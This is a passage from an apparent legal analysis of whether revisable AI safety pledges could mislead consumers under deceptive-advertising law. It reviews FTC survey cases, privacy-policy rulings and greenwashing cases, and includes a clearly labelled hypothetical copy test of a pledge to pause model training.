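The Seventh Circuit upheld the rule and did not think the law required the FTC to use outside evidence, but it acknowledged "a compelling argument" that the agency should normally do so. Judge Daniel Manion worried in a separate opinion that a company could commission a survey, find that nobody was misled, and still lose because the commissioners read the advertisement differently. He expected cautious companies to respond by saying little or nothing about their products. A cautious AI developer might similarly replace a specific pledge with "We take safety seriously", which outsiders could not check.

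A law-review note on the case, *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising*, proposed that the FTC issue interpretive rules on the subject. Andrews and Maronick (1995) observed that the agency often gave outside evidence substantial weight even though it did not have to.

The argument against requiring surveys is that they cost money and rarely settle anything. Kraft, Cyberspace.com and the FTC in the DirecTV case all relied on surveys of what people understood, and each tribunal found the survey flawed or irrelevant. If the law always required a survey, a company could clearly imply something false and then spend years disputing the questionnaire. Companies also have some protection because an implied claim must be reasonably clear, and the DirecTV judge's own reading favored the company.

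The same pledge could be found deceptive in one proceeding and acceptable in another, depending on whether the FTC's commissioners or a trial judge interprets it first. The Seventh Circuit deferred to the commissioners' reading because it considered them more experienced with advertising than judges are. When the FTC sues in federal court, as it did with DirecTV, it has to persuade a trial judge who owes its interpretation no such deference.

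Judges also read a safety pledge differently from customers. They know that organizations reserve the power to amend their policies, and they know where to look for the clause, so they may underestimate how easily a customer would miss it. But they will probably read the pledge after the developer has withdrawn it, alongside a complaint that quotes the clause, which may make the opening sentence seem more misleading than it did to its first readers. A judge cannot tell which effect is stronger by rereading the sentence.

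## Proof from surveys and experiments

In a copy test, researchers show a disputed statement to people who, unlike a judge, have never heard of the dispute, and ask what they think it means. The FTC has to look for outside evidence of this kind when it cannot confidently find an implied claim by reading the statement. *In the Matter of ECM BioFilms, Inc.* is a 2015 decision about supposedly biodegradable plastic in which Commissioner McSweeny wrote that consumer surveys are especially informative, above all if they are designed as experiments.

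### How a copy test works

The researcher first decides whose understanding matters. For a label on a plastic bag, that is nearly every adult. For the sample pledge on a sales page, it would be people who pay for a chatbot or are considering it.

The researcher then randomly assigns these people to two groups. The test group sees the statement as the company published it. The control group sees the same statement without the feature that the complaint is about, or with the missing information added. Random assignment should make the groups similar in their prior beliefs, how carefully they read and how often they guess. If many more people in the test group give the mistaken answer, the difference between the two versions is the likely cause.

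Open questions come first, such as "What, if anything, does this page tell you about the company's plans?", so that people answer in their own words before they see any suggested answers. Closed questions, which offer a list of answers, follow. They reveal messages that people absorbed but didn't think to mention, but they also invite guessing, so a good list includes "not sure" and "the page doesn't say". The researcher then subtracts the control group's rate of mistaken answers from the test group's to estimate the share of people the statement itself misled.

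An older FTC case shows why both kinds of question are useful. Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream, contained no aspirin. In one survey that McSweeny describes, only about 3 to 5 percent of people who had seen a television advertisement for the cream mentioned aspirin without prompting. When interviewers prompted them, 22 percent said it contained aspirin, compared with 5 or 6 percent for two competing products. In a second survey, 38 percent of people who saw an Aspercreme advertisement believed the product contained aspirin, compared with 5 percent of those who saw a competitor's advertisement instead, a difference of 33 percentage points.

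The FTC has never set a minimum share of consumers who must be misled. According to McSweeny, it had accepted figures from 10 to 22 percent as a significant minority in earlier cases. It has not always required a control group, at least for open-ended questions, where there is less bias to correct for. But in Kraft it rejected a closed-ended survey because the researchers had done nothing to correct for bias.

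### Four surveys about one word

ECM BioFilms sold an additive that was supposed to make plastic biodegradable. The FTC's staff argued that the word "biodegradable", used alone, implied that the plastic would break down completely in a landfill within a reasonably short time. The commissioners agreed that the word must imply some time limit, because almost everything decays eventually. They could not tell from reading the claim what that limit was, so the case depended on surveys.

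The staff's expert, Dr. Frederick, used pop-up questions on news and entertainment websites. Anyone who wanted to read the page had to answer one question or pay. He collected almost 29,000 answers to about 60 questions, though each of the questions that mattered most went to only 200 to 268 people. Some saw or read about a plastic item with a biodegradable label, and others about the same kind of item without one. The shares who expected it to decompose within five years were:

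| Item | With label | Without label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food container | 56% | 21% | 35 points |
| Plastic bag | 57% | 25% | 32 points |
| Plastic package | 64% | 22% | 42 points |
| Water bottle | 67–70% | 18% | 49–52 points |

ECM objected that Frederick had counted only answers with a number and a unit of time, such as "two years", which excluded "it depends" and "I don't know" along with nonsensical answers. McSweeny recalculated the results as if everyone excluded had expected the plastic to last longer than five years. The difference fell to 28 points for the container and 20 for the bag, which was still enough.

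ECM's own survey helped to prove the case against it. Its expert, Dr. Stewart, telephoned 400 people on landlines and first asked them, as an open question, what "biodegradable" meant. ECM stressed that only 3 percent answered with a specific time. Frederick replied that hardly anyone would mention time if asked what "melt" means, yet people still have an idea of how long an ice cube lasts. When Stewart's interviewers asked directly how long something biodegradable would take to decompose, 64 percent of those who gave a definite time said five years or less. By Stewart's count, that was 23 percent of all 400 people.

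The same disagreement would arise over a safety pledge. If researchers ask what the sample pledge means, few people will volunteer that the developer cannot withdraw it, but that omission would not show that they think the developer can.

The commissioners refused to rely on two older surveys. In one, the possible answers included many short periods, from "1 month or less" to "1 year", and the question did not specify plastic. In the other, an online survey, people read that ordinary plastic takes hundreds of years to decompose before answering the question about biodegradable plastic. A survey about pledges would have a similar flaw if it mentioned early on that AI companies had dropped some of their pledges.

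Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen would have rejected Frederick's survey too. She argued in *Partial Dissent of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen* that Google guessed people's age and sex from their browsing and had no such information for at least 30 percent of them. Unlike a telephone survey, which a bored respondent can end by hanging up, a pop-up stays until the respondent types an answer.

Ohlhausen's best point was about how much the results depended on the question. Frederick had also shown people a picture of a bag with ECM's actual logo, without mentioning the logo in the question. With every answer counted, the label made a difference of only 10 points, compared with the 52 he had found for a water bottle with an invented label. Ohlhausen thought the picture of ECM's logo was closer to what shoppers saw. The majority answered that the logo had been too small to read on many screens,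 so that version of the question had tested very little.

The objection is serious for anyone testing a pledge, because a questionnaire that quotes the pledge's opening sentence ensures that people notice it, while real customers might skim past it. Such a test can show what attentive readers understand, but researchers would need web statistics or eye-tracking to show how many people read attentively.

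The commissioners also disagreed about how to treat false beliefs that people already held. A quarter of Frederick's respondents expected an ordinary, unlabeled plastic bag to decompose within five years. Ohlhausen wanted the FTC to separate such beliefs from the effect of ECM's claim. She asked whether the maker of an ordinary bag would otherwise have to announce that it is not biodegradable. The majority replied that no precedent required this separation in general, though Frederick's control questions had made it possible.

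She also denied that a minority's misunderstanding is enough on its own. In her view, the FTC must first find an interpretation reasonable, and the company then cannot defend itself by showing that only a minority shares it. She pointed out that in the precedents with low percentages, the commissioners had already found the claim through their own reading, and the surveys only confirmed it. On her approach, a survey finding that 15 percent of customers think a pledge is irrevocable would not by itself show that the belief is reasonable.

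In 2012, ECM tried to fix its claim by adding that the plastic would biodegrade "in some period greater than a year". The FTC found that this, too, implied a reasonably short time. Its staff had argued that people's estimates cluster around any number they are given, an effect psychologists call anchoring, so "greater than a year" suggested a period not much longer than a year. A developer could make the same mistake by illustrating its revision clause with one remote example, such as a national emergency.

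The federal appeals court in Cincinnati denied ECM's petition for review in March 2017 (Justia's *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017)).

### A qualification people read past

ECM's qualification was vague, but the FTC has also tested a short, familiar and prominent one, "up to". In *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim*, Hastak and Murphy (2012) studied a print advertisement for replacement windows with the headline "PROVEN TO SAVE UP TO 47% ON YOUR HEATING AND COOLING BILLS!" Interviewers approached 360 people in shopping malls, according to Mondaq (2012), and each person saw one of three versions of the advertisement.

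One version of the advertisement had the original headline, which promised savings of "up to" 47 percent. Another left out "up to". The third kept those words and added in fine print that the average saving was 25 percent. When interviewers asked how much the advertisement said people would save, 46 percent of those who saw the original answered "47 percent", according to the consumer website Mouse Print. Only 26 percent remembered the words "up to". Among those who saw the version without "up to", 58 percent answered "47 percent", compared with 37 percent of those who saw the version with fine print.

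According to Today, the words "up to" were in the same size and style of type as the rest of the claim, yet an FTC official concluded that people "didn't think the words 'up to' qualified the claim at all".

Hastak and Murphy also asked what people personally believed, as distinct from what they thought the advertisement said. Among those who saw the original, 26.3 percent thought that all or almost all users could expect to save about 47 percent. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What Is the FTC Up To* (2012), reports that removing "up to" made no statistically significant difference to this figure. The fine print reduced it to 13 percent, a statistically significant drop.

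The disclosure halved the share of people who held the most optimistic belief, but it reduced the share who reported a 47 percent saving by only nine points. With about 120 people in each group, a nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The fine print may have worked better than "up to" because it gave people a number to expect. "We may revise this policy" is more like "up to". It is accurate and familiar, but it gives readers no idea what is likely to happen. A developer that wanted to change people's expectations might do better to write, if it were true, "We have revised this policy nine times, and once removed its main commitment".

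The FTC took the study as support for its view that companies making "up to" claims should be able to show that customers are likely to get the maximum under normal circumstances. When it settled with the window company, it had said that the settlement did not set a rule for other "up to" claims, so the study has been more influential as evidence of how readers understand such claims than as law.

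### "Free" tax returns

Both studies measured how people reacted to a particular message. A survey can also ask customers what they believe after years of advertising, wherever the belief came from. The FTC relied on such a survey in its case against Intuit, which advertised its TurboTax software as free. The free edition was only for people with "simple tax returns", and about two-thirds of American taxpayers did not qualify.

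In March 2022 Professor Novemsky, the FTC staff's expert, surveyed 607 people who did not qualify to file for free with TurboTax and had not yet filed that year. Of those who had used TurboTax in the previous three years, 24.1 percent wrongly thought they could use it for free. The FTC found this striking because recent users should have been the hardest to mislead.

Novemsky did not show anyone an advertisement and had no control group. Intuit argued that he therefore could not tell whether the advertising, the questionnaire or something else had caused the mistake. The FTC replied that the advertising had already reached almost everyone who could have served as a control. Between 2018 and 2022, viewers had seen "free" TurboTax advertisements on television more than 19 billion times, or over a hundred times per taxpayer. Intuit had also run 72 percent of the television advertising for free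 tax preparation, and in its own copy tests the advertisements had made people more likely to think they could file for free.

Intuit said the closed questions had encouraged guessing. Novemsky had told people not to guess and offered "I'm not sure" as an answer. He had also pretested the questionnaire, and nobody in the pretest could guess who was paying for it. Fewer than 1 percent of respondents in the final survey indicated that the questions had influenced their answers.

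Intuit's expert, Professor Hauser, had assistants exclude anyone whose closed answer seemed inconsistent with what they wrote in their own words. He then found that about 22.5 percent of people who had not recently used TurboTax had the wrong impression. Novemsky found that the assistants had excluded people for being confused in the way the FTC was complaining about. One had written that simple returns were free and that he or she had "just simple income forms", which was wrong. After correcting such cases, Novemsky put the figure at 46 percent, about twice Hauser's figure from the same answers. Even Hauser's figure was above the range the FTC had accepted before.

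At the end of the survey, Novemsky had to tell respondents that it was for the FTC and let them withdraw their answers, and 164 did. Intuit suggested that these were its sympathizers. Even on the extreme assumption that all 164 had understood the offer and had not recently used TurboTax, 37.5 percent of the respondents who had not recently used it would still have been misled.

Intuit also objected that Novemsky's survey left out the invitation to visit its website. It compared the survey to one about "Nature Fusion" shampoo, which the Ninth Circuit had dismissed as uninformative because the researchers showed people the front of the bottle but not the ingredients on the back. The FTC answered that the invitation did not explain what a simple return was, and that letting people study the website first would be like letting them read the contract before asking what an advertisement meant.

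No court has fully tested the survey. On March 20, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the FTC's order on constitutional grounds. Judge Edith Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*, wrote that claims of deceptive advertising resemble old actions for fraud, so a federal court has to decide them rather than the FTC in its own proceedings. The court did not rule on Intuit's argument that the evidence was too weak. The government chose not to appeal, and the Department of Justice's *Intuit, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a letter to the Speaker of the House, notes that the FTC can still bring such claims in federal court.

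That change could matter a great deal for survey evidence. In the ECM case, the administrative judge who heard both experts preferred Stewart's survey, but the commissioners reweighed the evidence and preferred Frederick's. An appeals court is much less free to reconsider a trial judge's view of the experts. Jones also noted that the FTC may have to prove its case against Intuit to a higher standard. If the agency challenged a safety pledge in federal court, it would need a survey that could persuade a skeptical trial judge the first time.

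Novemsky's design would suit a pledge that people had mostly heard about from others. But Intuit had paid for most of the messages about free filing, whereas much of what the public knows about a safety pledge comes from the news. Without a control group, a researcher could not tell whether customers got the idea of a permanent promise from the developer or from news coverage.

### What people think a privacy policy is

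People can also form a belief about a document from its name. Joseph Turow, who studies media and advertising at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in *Americans and Online Privacy* (2003) that 57 percent of surveyed adults who used the internet at home believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other sites or companies. But a privacy policy only describes what a company does with people's data, which may include selling it.

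The mistake persisted in later surveys. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow and two colleagues found that 65 percent of American internet users did not know that a site with a privacy policy might still share their information without permission. The Pew Research Center worded the question differently in 2014 and found that 52 percent of respondents wrongly thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential.

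These people inferred protection from the fact that a privacy policy existed, not from misreading a clause, and many had presumably never opened one. If customers think about safety frameworks in the same way, it makes little difference to most of them whether the revision clause is on page 1 or page 21, because they won't read either page. The document's name and the developer's descriptions of it elsewhere would matter more.

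The comparison is limited because Turow asked what a policy promises, not whether the company can change it, and someone could misunderstand the promise but still know that it can be changed. His survey also used true-or-false statements and had no control group, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. To learn whether the word "commitment" has a similar effect, a researcher could give two groups the same text, titled "Our safety commitment" for one group and "Our current safety policy" for the other.

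General polls about trust in AI companies can't show whether people think a safety pledge can be revised, either. Someone may distrust a developer and still believe its published pledge is binding, while someone else may trust the developer because they expect it to change its policies sensibly.

### How people read silence

According to one economic theory, silence should not mislead anyone. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, on a scale from 1 to 5, and may reveal it or say nothing but cannot lie. If buyers assumed that silent sellers were average, they would guess 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would reveal it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a seller with a 3 would reveal it too. That leaves 1 and 2, and a seller with a 2 would rather reveal it than have buyers guess 1.5. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would correctly take silence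 to mean a 1.

The theory implies that a developer whose pledge was irrevocable would say so prominently, and that sensible readers would conclude from its silence that the pledge can be withdrawn.

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one. Players usually revealed high numbers but often stayed silent about low ones, and they earned more by doing so. Guessers took silence as a sign of a low number, but their guesses were still too high on average. They became more skeptical of silence when they learned the true number after each round.

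Customers of an AI developer rarely get such feedback, since a pledge may stand for years before anyone finds out how firm it was. Their task is also harder, because the guessers knew that a number existed and that the other player was withholding it, while a customer may never think to ask who can revise a pledge. But customers can consider the developer's reputation, and journalists and rivals can point out a revision clause, whereas the guessers had no such help.

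Investors get more practice at interpreting silence than the experiment's participants did. Even so, the experiment makes it plausible that some investors find silence reassuring, as Moab argued without success in the *Macquarie* case.

In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Todd Rogers and four colleagues studied a kind of half-truth they call paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. More than half of the business executives they surveyed admitted to doing it in at least some of their negotiations. In simulated negotiations, it helped people get better deals. Those who paltered thought it more ethical than lying, but people who discovered that someone had paltered to them judged it almost as harshly as a lie and trusted the person less.

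The study is about paltering, which is deliberate by definition, so it cannot show that any developer meant to mislead. It does suggest that arguments about true statements become so bitter because the speaker checks each sentence and finds nothing false, while the listener compares the overall impression with what happened.

### A copy test of the sample pledge

In a hypothetical copy test of a safety pledge, a critic hires a researcher to test a developer's announcement, which quotes "We will not train a more capable model until these safeguards are in place" and links to the full framework. The researcher recruits 600 adults who pay for a chatbot or have considered paying for one in the past six months, and randomly assigns 300 to each of two versions of the announcement.

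The test group sees the announcement as the developer published it. The control group sees the same page with one more sentence directly under the promise, in the same type: "Our board can change or withdraw this commitment at any time, including before the safeguards are ready."

Everyone first answers an open question about what the page says, then reads: "Suppose the safeguards turn out to be slow and expensive, and the board wants to train a more capable model before they are ready. Based on this page, which of these is closest to your understanding?" The researcher varies the order of the answers.

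| Answer | Announcement as published | With prominent revision clause |
|---|---|---|
| The company would have to stop until the safeguards are ready | 46% | 18% |
| The company could change its policy and then go ahead | 17% | 61% |
| The page doesn't say | 21% | 9% |
| Not sure | 16% | 12% |

The difference in the top row is 28 points. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the true difference is probably between 21 and 35 points. Even 21 points is near the top of the range the FTC has accepted.

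The 18 percent who gave the same answer despite the prominent clause were guessing, reading carelessly, or perhaps assuming that some law would force the company to stop. About as many people in the test group presumably answered that way for the same reasons, so the critic should not claim that the announcement misled all 46 percent. The 28-point difference estimates the share of people who would have avoided the mistake if the developer had put a clear clause beside its promise.

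The page did not say whether the developer could rewrite its policy. Even so, 17 percent of people understood that it could, and another 21 percent noticed the omission. These figures suggest that some customers know policies can change, but they make it hard to argue that everyone does.

### How the developer's expert would attack it

The developer's expert would probably object first to the added sentence. It differs in both position and wording from the clause in the developer's framework, which reads only "We may revise this policy". The critic has therefore compared the announcement with a disclosure blunter than most companies would write.

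The researcher could answer by testing another group, who see the developer's own clause beside the promise. Suppose 35 percent of them say the company would have to stop. Moving the clause would then account for only 11 of the 28 points, and making it plainer for the other 17. With a margin of error of about 8 points, moving the clause alone could account for as few as 3. The critic would have to argue that the developer's clause was too vague as well as too far from the promise.

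The expert would also dispute what the top answer means. "The company would have to stop" correctly describes the policy in force, which is how Evan Hubinger used the word "commitment". Some people may have chosen it while assuming that the board could amend the policy first. The second answer on the list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A follow-up question, "Could the company withdraw this promise before the safeguards are ready?", would test revisability better.

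A survey that left out the framework would draw the same objection as the shampoo survey. If the critic is challenging only the announcement, the researcher can reply that this is the page customers saw. The researcher would still be wise to give another group a working link and record how many people open the framework and reach the clause.

How the researcher treats uncertain answers could change the result more than any of this. If the researcher dropped everyone who answered "not sure" or "the page doesn't say", the share saying the company would have to stop would rise to 73 percent in the test group and 23 percent in the control group, and the difference between the groups would grow from 28 points to 50. Both sides disputed such exclusions in the ECM and Intuit cases, so the critic would do better to report the 28-point difference.

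Timing is harder to fix, because the developer may have withdrawn the pledge amid wide publicity before anyone runs the survey. People who remember the news will know that such promises can change, so their answers would make the announcement look less misleading than it was. The researcher could exclude people who had heard about the withdrawal, but they may be the customers who cared most about safety.

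Finally, the expert would point out that nobody in the survey had to choose a product. A separate experiment could offer people two chatbots at realistic prices and tell them, at random, that one maker has a binding safety pledge, a pledge its board can withdraw, or no pledge. If the binding pledge attracts no more buyers than the revisable one, the 28 points measure a misunderstanding that doesn't affect what people buy.

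## How earlier conditional or changed corporate promises were judged

A critic who cannot afford a survey can still cite how regulators and courts have treated other companies' promises. Companies made promises about data privacy, emissions and dam safety long before anyone promised to pause an AI model. Many of those promises were conditional, and some changed. Several disputes over them ended in settlements, which set no precedent.

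### A privacy promise with a revision clause

Gateway Learning sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programs to parents. Under the heading "Our Promise of Privacy" on its website, it told customers that it did not "sell, rent or loan" their personal information without their explicit consent, and promised not to give anyone personal information about children under 13. Farther down, under the question "Will this policy change?", Gateway allowed for changes to its practices. It promised to announce any material change on the site or by email and to let customers opt out.

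In April 2003, before changing its privacy policy, Gateway began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with the age range and sex of their children. On June 20 it posted a new policy that allowed it to share customers' details. It did not indicate that the policy had changed, and it kept renting out information collected under the old one. It stopped around July 1, after earning $4,608 from the rentals.

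*In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) was the FTC's first case over a material change to a privacy policy. The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by renting out their data after promising not to, and by failing to give the notice of material changes it had promised. It also alleged that Gateway had acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information customers had provided under the old one.

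The revision clause did not protect Gateway and added to its problems, because the company also broke the clause's promise of notice. Since Gateway ignored its own clause, the case does not settle whether emailing every customer and honoring every opt-out request would have protected it. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) suggests that this might have helped, because it bases the unfairness charge partly on the lack of sufficient notice. But the order was stricter than the clause, requiring customers to actively agree before Gateway applies a material change to information it already holds, whereas the clause had left it to customers to object.

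The final order, which the FTC (2004) issued that September, does not prevent Gateway from adopting new rules for information it collects later. This helps an AI developer that withdraws a pledge before training a new model, because it is changing its future conduct rather than its treatment of something customers have already given it. A customer in the middle of a long contract is closer to the people whose data Gateway already held. The hospital group that signed for three years because of the sample pledge could not easily leave when the developer withdrew it.

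The FTC offered no survey, since Gateway's promises were explicit, and it did not allege that anyone had overlooked the revision clause. It described the injury as unwanted mail and telemarketing calls, a small nuisance for each customer. No court considered whether that injury was enough to support an unfairness claim. Gateway gave up $4,608 and, according to ClickZ's *"Hooked on Phonics" Firm Settles FTC Privacy Charges*, admitted no guilt.

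### Facebook's "more control"

Facebook told its users about a privacy change but, according to the FTC, left out something they would have minded, which was that the change overrode privacy choices they had already made. On November 19, 2009, Facebook changed its privacy policy to designate some information as publicly available, including people's names, profile pictures and lists of friends. In December it began applying the change to information that users had already restricted. This affected about 586,000 people who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile, and about 2.5 million who had let anyone find them in a search but hidden their profile picture.

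Facebook made every user click through several pages about the change. On the first, it announced that it was making changes "to give you more control of your information" and mentioned that some information, "like your name and current city", would be public. The next pages let users choose between Facebook's recommended settings and their "Old Settings". In its complaint, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, the FTC alleged that these pages did not adequately disclose that some of the old settings would no longer work.

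The FTC charged Facebook with deception for telling users they were gaining control without making clear where they were losing it. It also charged Facebook with unfairness for changing its promises and applying the change to old information without informed consent. The harms it listed included the exposure of people's political views or sexual orientation to employers and others.

The complaint does not discuss whether Facebook had reserved the power to change its policy, so the case reveals little about the value of such a clause. The order is more informative because it requires Facebook to tell users clearly and get their express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allow. The notice must be separate from the privacy policy, so a sentence in the policy is not enough. Facebook settled in 2012 without admitting that it had broken the law.

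Facebook's first page and Anthropic's announcement of its February 2026 policy rewrite both opened with what was improving, so a critic could compare them. But Anthropic stated the limits of its commitment in the introduction to the new policy, while the pages Facebook's users clicked through had no similarly clear statement. Facebook also asked people to make a choice based on what it told them. Anthropic did not ask this of its readers, though subscribers could cancel.

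### The FTC's warnings to AI companies

In early 2024 FTC staff applied these privacy cases to AI companies in two blog posts. In January they told companies that sell access to their models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", including in promotional material. They warned against secretly changing terms or burying a disclosure behind links or in fine print. They also warned about omissions, citing a photo app whose maker said it used facial recognition only if people turned it on but left out that this was true only in some places.

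A company that has promised to protect its users' data may be tempted to rewrite the promise so that it can train AI on the data. In February the FTC warned that this may be unfair or deceptive if users learn of the change only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". It cited Gateway and a genetic-testing company that had allegedly widened the range of businesses with which it could share customers' existing data, without telling those customers. The FTC added that people drawn in by an attractive promise may find it hard to switch to another service.

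If a developer publishes its new framework and a changelog before training a model, the amendment is not surreptitious, though customers may not notice it, and it is not retroactive in the sense the FTC meant. The January sentence about keeping commitments is broader and more useful to a critic. But FTC staff wrote both posts mainly about customers' data, and neither has the force of law.

Mondaq's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* describes a more recent case of this kind, in which a dating service allegedly shared users' photos and other information with an AI company in conflict with its privacy policy. As in Gateway's first months of renting, the promise was still in force at the time of the alleged breach, which would not be true of a developer that amended its pledge before acting.

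### Santos's roadmap to net zero

Climate pledges resemble safety pledges more than privacy promises do, because they describe what a company will do over many years and the benefit goes to the public at large.

In December 2020 the Australian gas producer Santos told investors it aimed to cut emissions from its operations and the energy it bought by 26 to 30 percent by 2030, and to net zero by 2040. It showed the steps on a slide that became known in the later lawsuit as the Net Zero Roadmap. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), an advocacy group that owned shares in Santos, sued in 2021.

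ACCR's complaint was largely about what Santos did not disclose. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary in *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* (2026), ACCR alleged that Santos presented its plan as clear and credible without disclosing that it excluded emissions from new projects after 2025 and from making hydrogen out of natural gas. ACCR also alleged that the plan relied on undisclosed or unreasonable assumptions, including "speculative" ways of reducing or offsetting emissions.

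Australian law treats a statement about the future as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it. ACCR argued that Santos therefore had to produce evidence of its grounds, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Such a rule makes promises easier to challenge, because outsiders seldom know how a company arrived at them. In the United States, under *Omnicare*, investors have to find the evidence themselves.

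Santos had testimony from current and former managers about how they had developed the targets, and evidence that its board had discussed and approved them in the months before the presentation. ACCR called only expert witnesses, so it offered no testimony from an investor about what the documents had led them to believe.

Justice Natalie Markovic dismissed all the claims against Santos in February 2026. She had to decide for herself who the audience was and what it knew. According to White & Case's *Australian Federal Court dismisses Santos greenwashing case*, she described a large and varied group of Australian and foreign investors who were interested in climate change but did not necessarily have any scientific knowledge. They would have read at least one of the three disputed documents and understood that a company's long-term objectives may change with its circumstances.

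The judge found that Santos's roadmap conveyed uncertainty both openly and by implication. Santos's climate report had distinguished what would happen from what was conditional or less certain. *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, quotes her conclusion that a reasonable reader would clearly see that "the pathway may need to be adapted" over twenty years.

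Santos is the most helpful of these cases for a developer that says everybody knows policies change. The court assumed, without survey evidence, that investors know this. A developer could argue that people who read a safety framework know it too, since AI moves even faster than energy.

But the judge was talking about changes to the pathway while the target stayed in place, whereas the revision clause in the sample pledge lets the developer remove the promise itself. Santos was also predicting what future markets, technology and regulation would allow, but a developer can stop training a model without anyone's help.

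Under the Australian rule, it would also matter whether the developer had reasonable grounds for saying it would pause, and a revision clause does not settle that. A board paper on what a long pause would cost and how the company would pay for it would be good evidence of such grounds. The legal journal LSJ notes that the court gave weight to how Santos had set its targets. Darnell (2026), in *Federal Court ruling in Santos case is 'not carte blanche for greenwashing'*, reports that Riona Moodley, an expert on climate litigation, warned that the ruling is not a free pass for companies.

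### TotalEnergies and its own scenario

Four months before the Santos decision, a Paris court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies, whose pledge sounded softer than Santos's. In 2021 the company changed its name from Total and advertised its "ambition" to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, "together with society". Three environmental groups sued over 44 of its communications, arguing that the ambition was incompatible with its plans to produce more oil and gas.

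The Paris Judicial Court (2025) first asked what each communication was for, because the French law in question covers only those directly connected with promoting or selling something to consumers. It excluded a manifesto about the company's new name, even though this had also appeared in the press and on YouTube. It also excluded social media posts that drew on the company's climate reports. That left three messages about carbon neutrality, all from the website where a subsidiary sold electricity and gas to households. One was on a page called "The 5 good reasons to choose us".

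TotalEnergies argued that an ambition is a hope and not a commitment. The judges replied that "ambition" and "commitment" amount to the same thing for a consumer. They considered what customers would take "carbon neutrality" to mean, and declined to assess whether the company's plan would work. TotalEnergies had presented its goal as a response to climate change, and its board had cited the 2015 Paris Agreement when it put the strategy to shareholders. The judges concluded that the advertising invoked the agreement's goal and the science behind it, according to which fossil fuels must be cut rapidly.

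Under its own scenario, TotalEnergies would continue to invest in oil and gas, but it did not tell customers this on its sales pages. The judges based their decision on that omission, finding that customers could wrongly believe that buying from the company helped build a low-carbon economy along the lines scientists recommended.

The phrase "together with society" worked somewhat like a competitor clause. TotalEnergies argued that the goal depended on a collective effort, which made its own part conditional. The judges thought the phrase only associated the company with the world's shared goal, and that consumers would see the company as committed "without nuance". A developer that writes "Together with the industry, we will pause if safeguards fall behind" may believe it has disclosed that it won't pause alone, but its customers could easily think the whole industry has agreed to pause.

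The judges relied mostly on their own reading to decide what customers understood. TotalEnergies had commissioned a survey suggesting that price was the deciding factor when French people choose their energy. The judges accepted that price still guides customers but thought, without citing a survey of their own, that environmental qualities increasingly matter too. An AI developer might therefore show that people choose chatbots on price and quality and still lose in Paris if the judges thought safety also mattered.

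The court ordered TotalEnergies to pay each group €8,000 and to post a link to the decision for 180 days. Insurance Journal's *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims* (2025) reports that the company also had to remove every statement the court had found misleading. Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025), from the law firm that defended the company, emphasizes that the court found only three of the 44 communications misleading and ordered the removal of one. The two accounts are compatible because the other two were already offline. TotalEnergies said it would not appeal, according to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025).

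A developer's safety framework is more like the manifesto than the sales pages, so a French court might never consider whether it misleads. That could change if the developer listed the opening sentence of its pledge among the reasons to subscribe. California's test in *Kasky* covers more statements made outside sales pages.

### From "commitment" to "goal"

Since September 27, 2026, EU Directive 2024/825 has set more specific rules for promises like TotalEnergies'. A company that makes a claim to consumers about its future environmental performance must have clear, public and verifiable commitments in a detailed and realistic plan. The plan must include measurable targets with deadlines and cover matters such as the resources needed to carry it out. An independent expert must check it regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. The Paris judges took the directive into account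 before it applied because they thought a national court should avoid interpreting national law in a way that would undermine the directive.

The directive covers only environmental claims, so it does not govern a promise to stop training AI models. If the same standard applied to the sample pledge, the developer could cite its published list of safeguards, but it would also need a budget, a timetable and an outside expert. The directive does not forbid a company from revising its plan, but the regular checks would make it harder to revise the plan unnoticed, and the expert could ask whether the company still had the money and staff to keep its promise.

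In March 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on the airline KLM's "Fly Responsibly" campaign and found 15 of the 19 statements before it misleading. It thought KLM had made vague environmental claims and overstated the benefits of measures such as tree planting and alternative fuels. Columbia Law School notes that KLM's claims about offsetting emissions lacked adequate, verifiable evidence. The court did not order a correction because KLM had already stopped using the statements. It also held that KLM could keep advertising flights without warning customers that flying is not sustainable. Likewise, a developer that makes no safety pledge can sell a chatbot without explaining when it would pause, but if it claims to be careful, it needs to be able to support the claim.

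New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meat company JBS in February 2024 over its promise to reach net zero by 2040. She alleged that JBS had no workable plan and intended to produce more meat. A judge dismissed the complaint in January 2025 but allowed the state to file a new one, and the two sides settled later that year. JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million and to describe net zero by 2040 as a goal or ambition instead of a pledge or commitment.

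That settlement assumes that consumers distinguish "ambition" from "commitment", which the Paris judges denied. Nobody tested either view with a survey. An AI developer can most easily make a pledge sound revisable by replacing "We commit to" with "We aim to". If the Paris judges are right about consumers, that change would do little, and the developer would need to state the condition explicitly.

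### Oil rigs and dams

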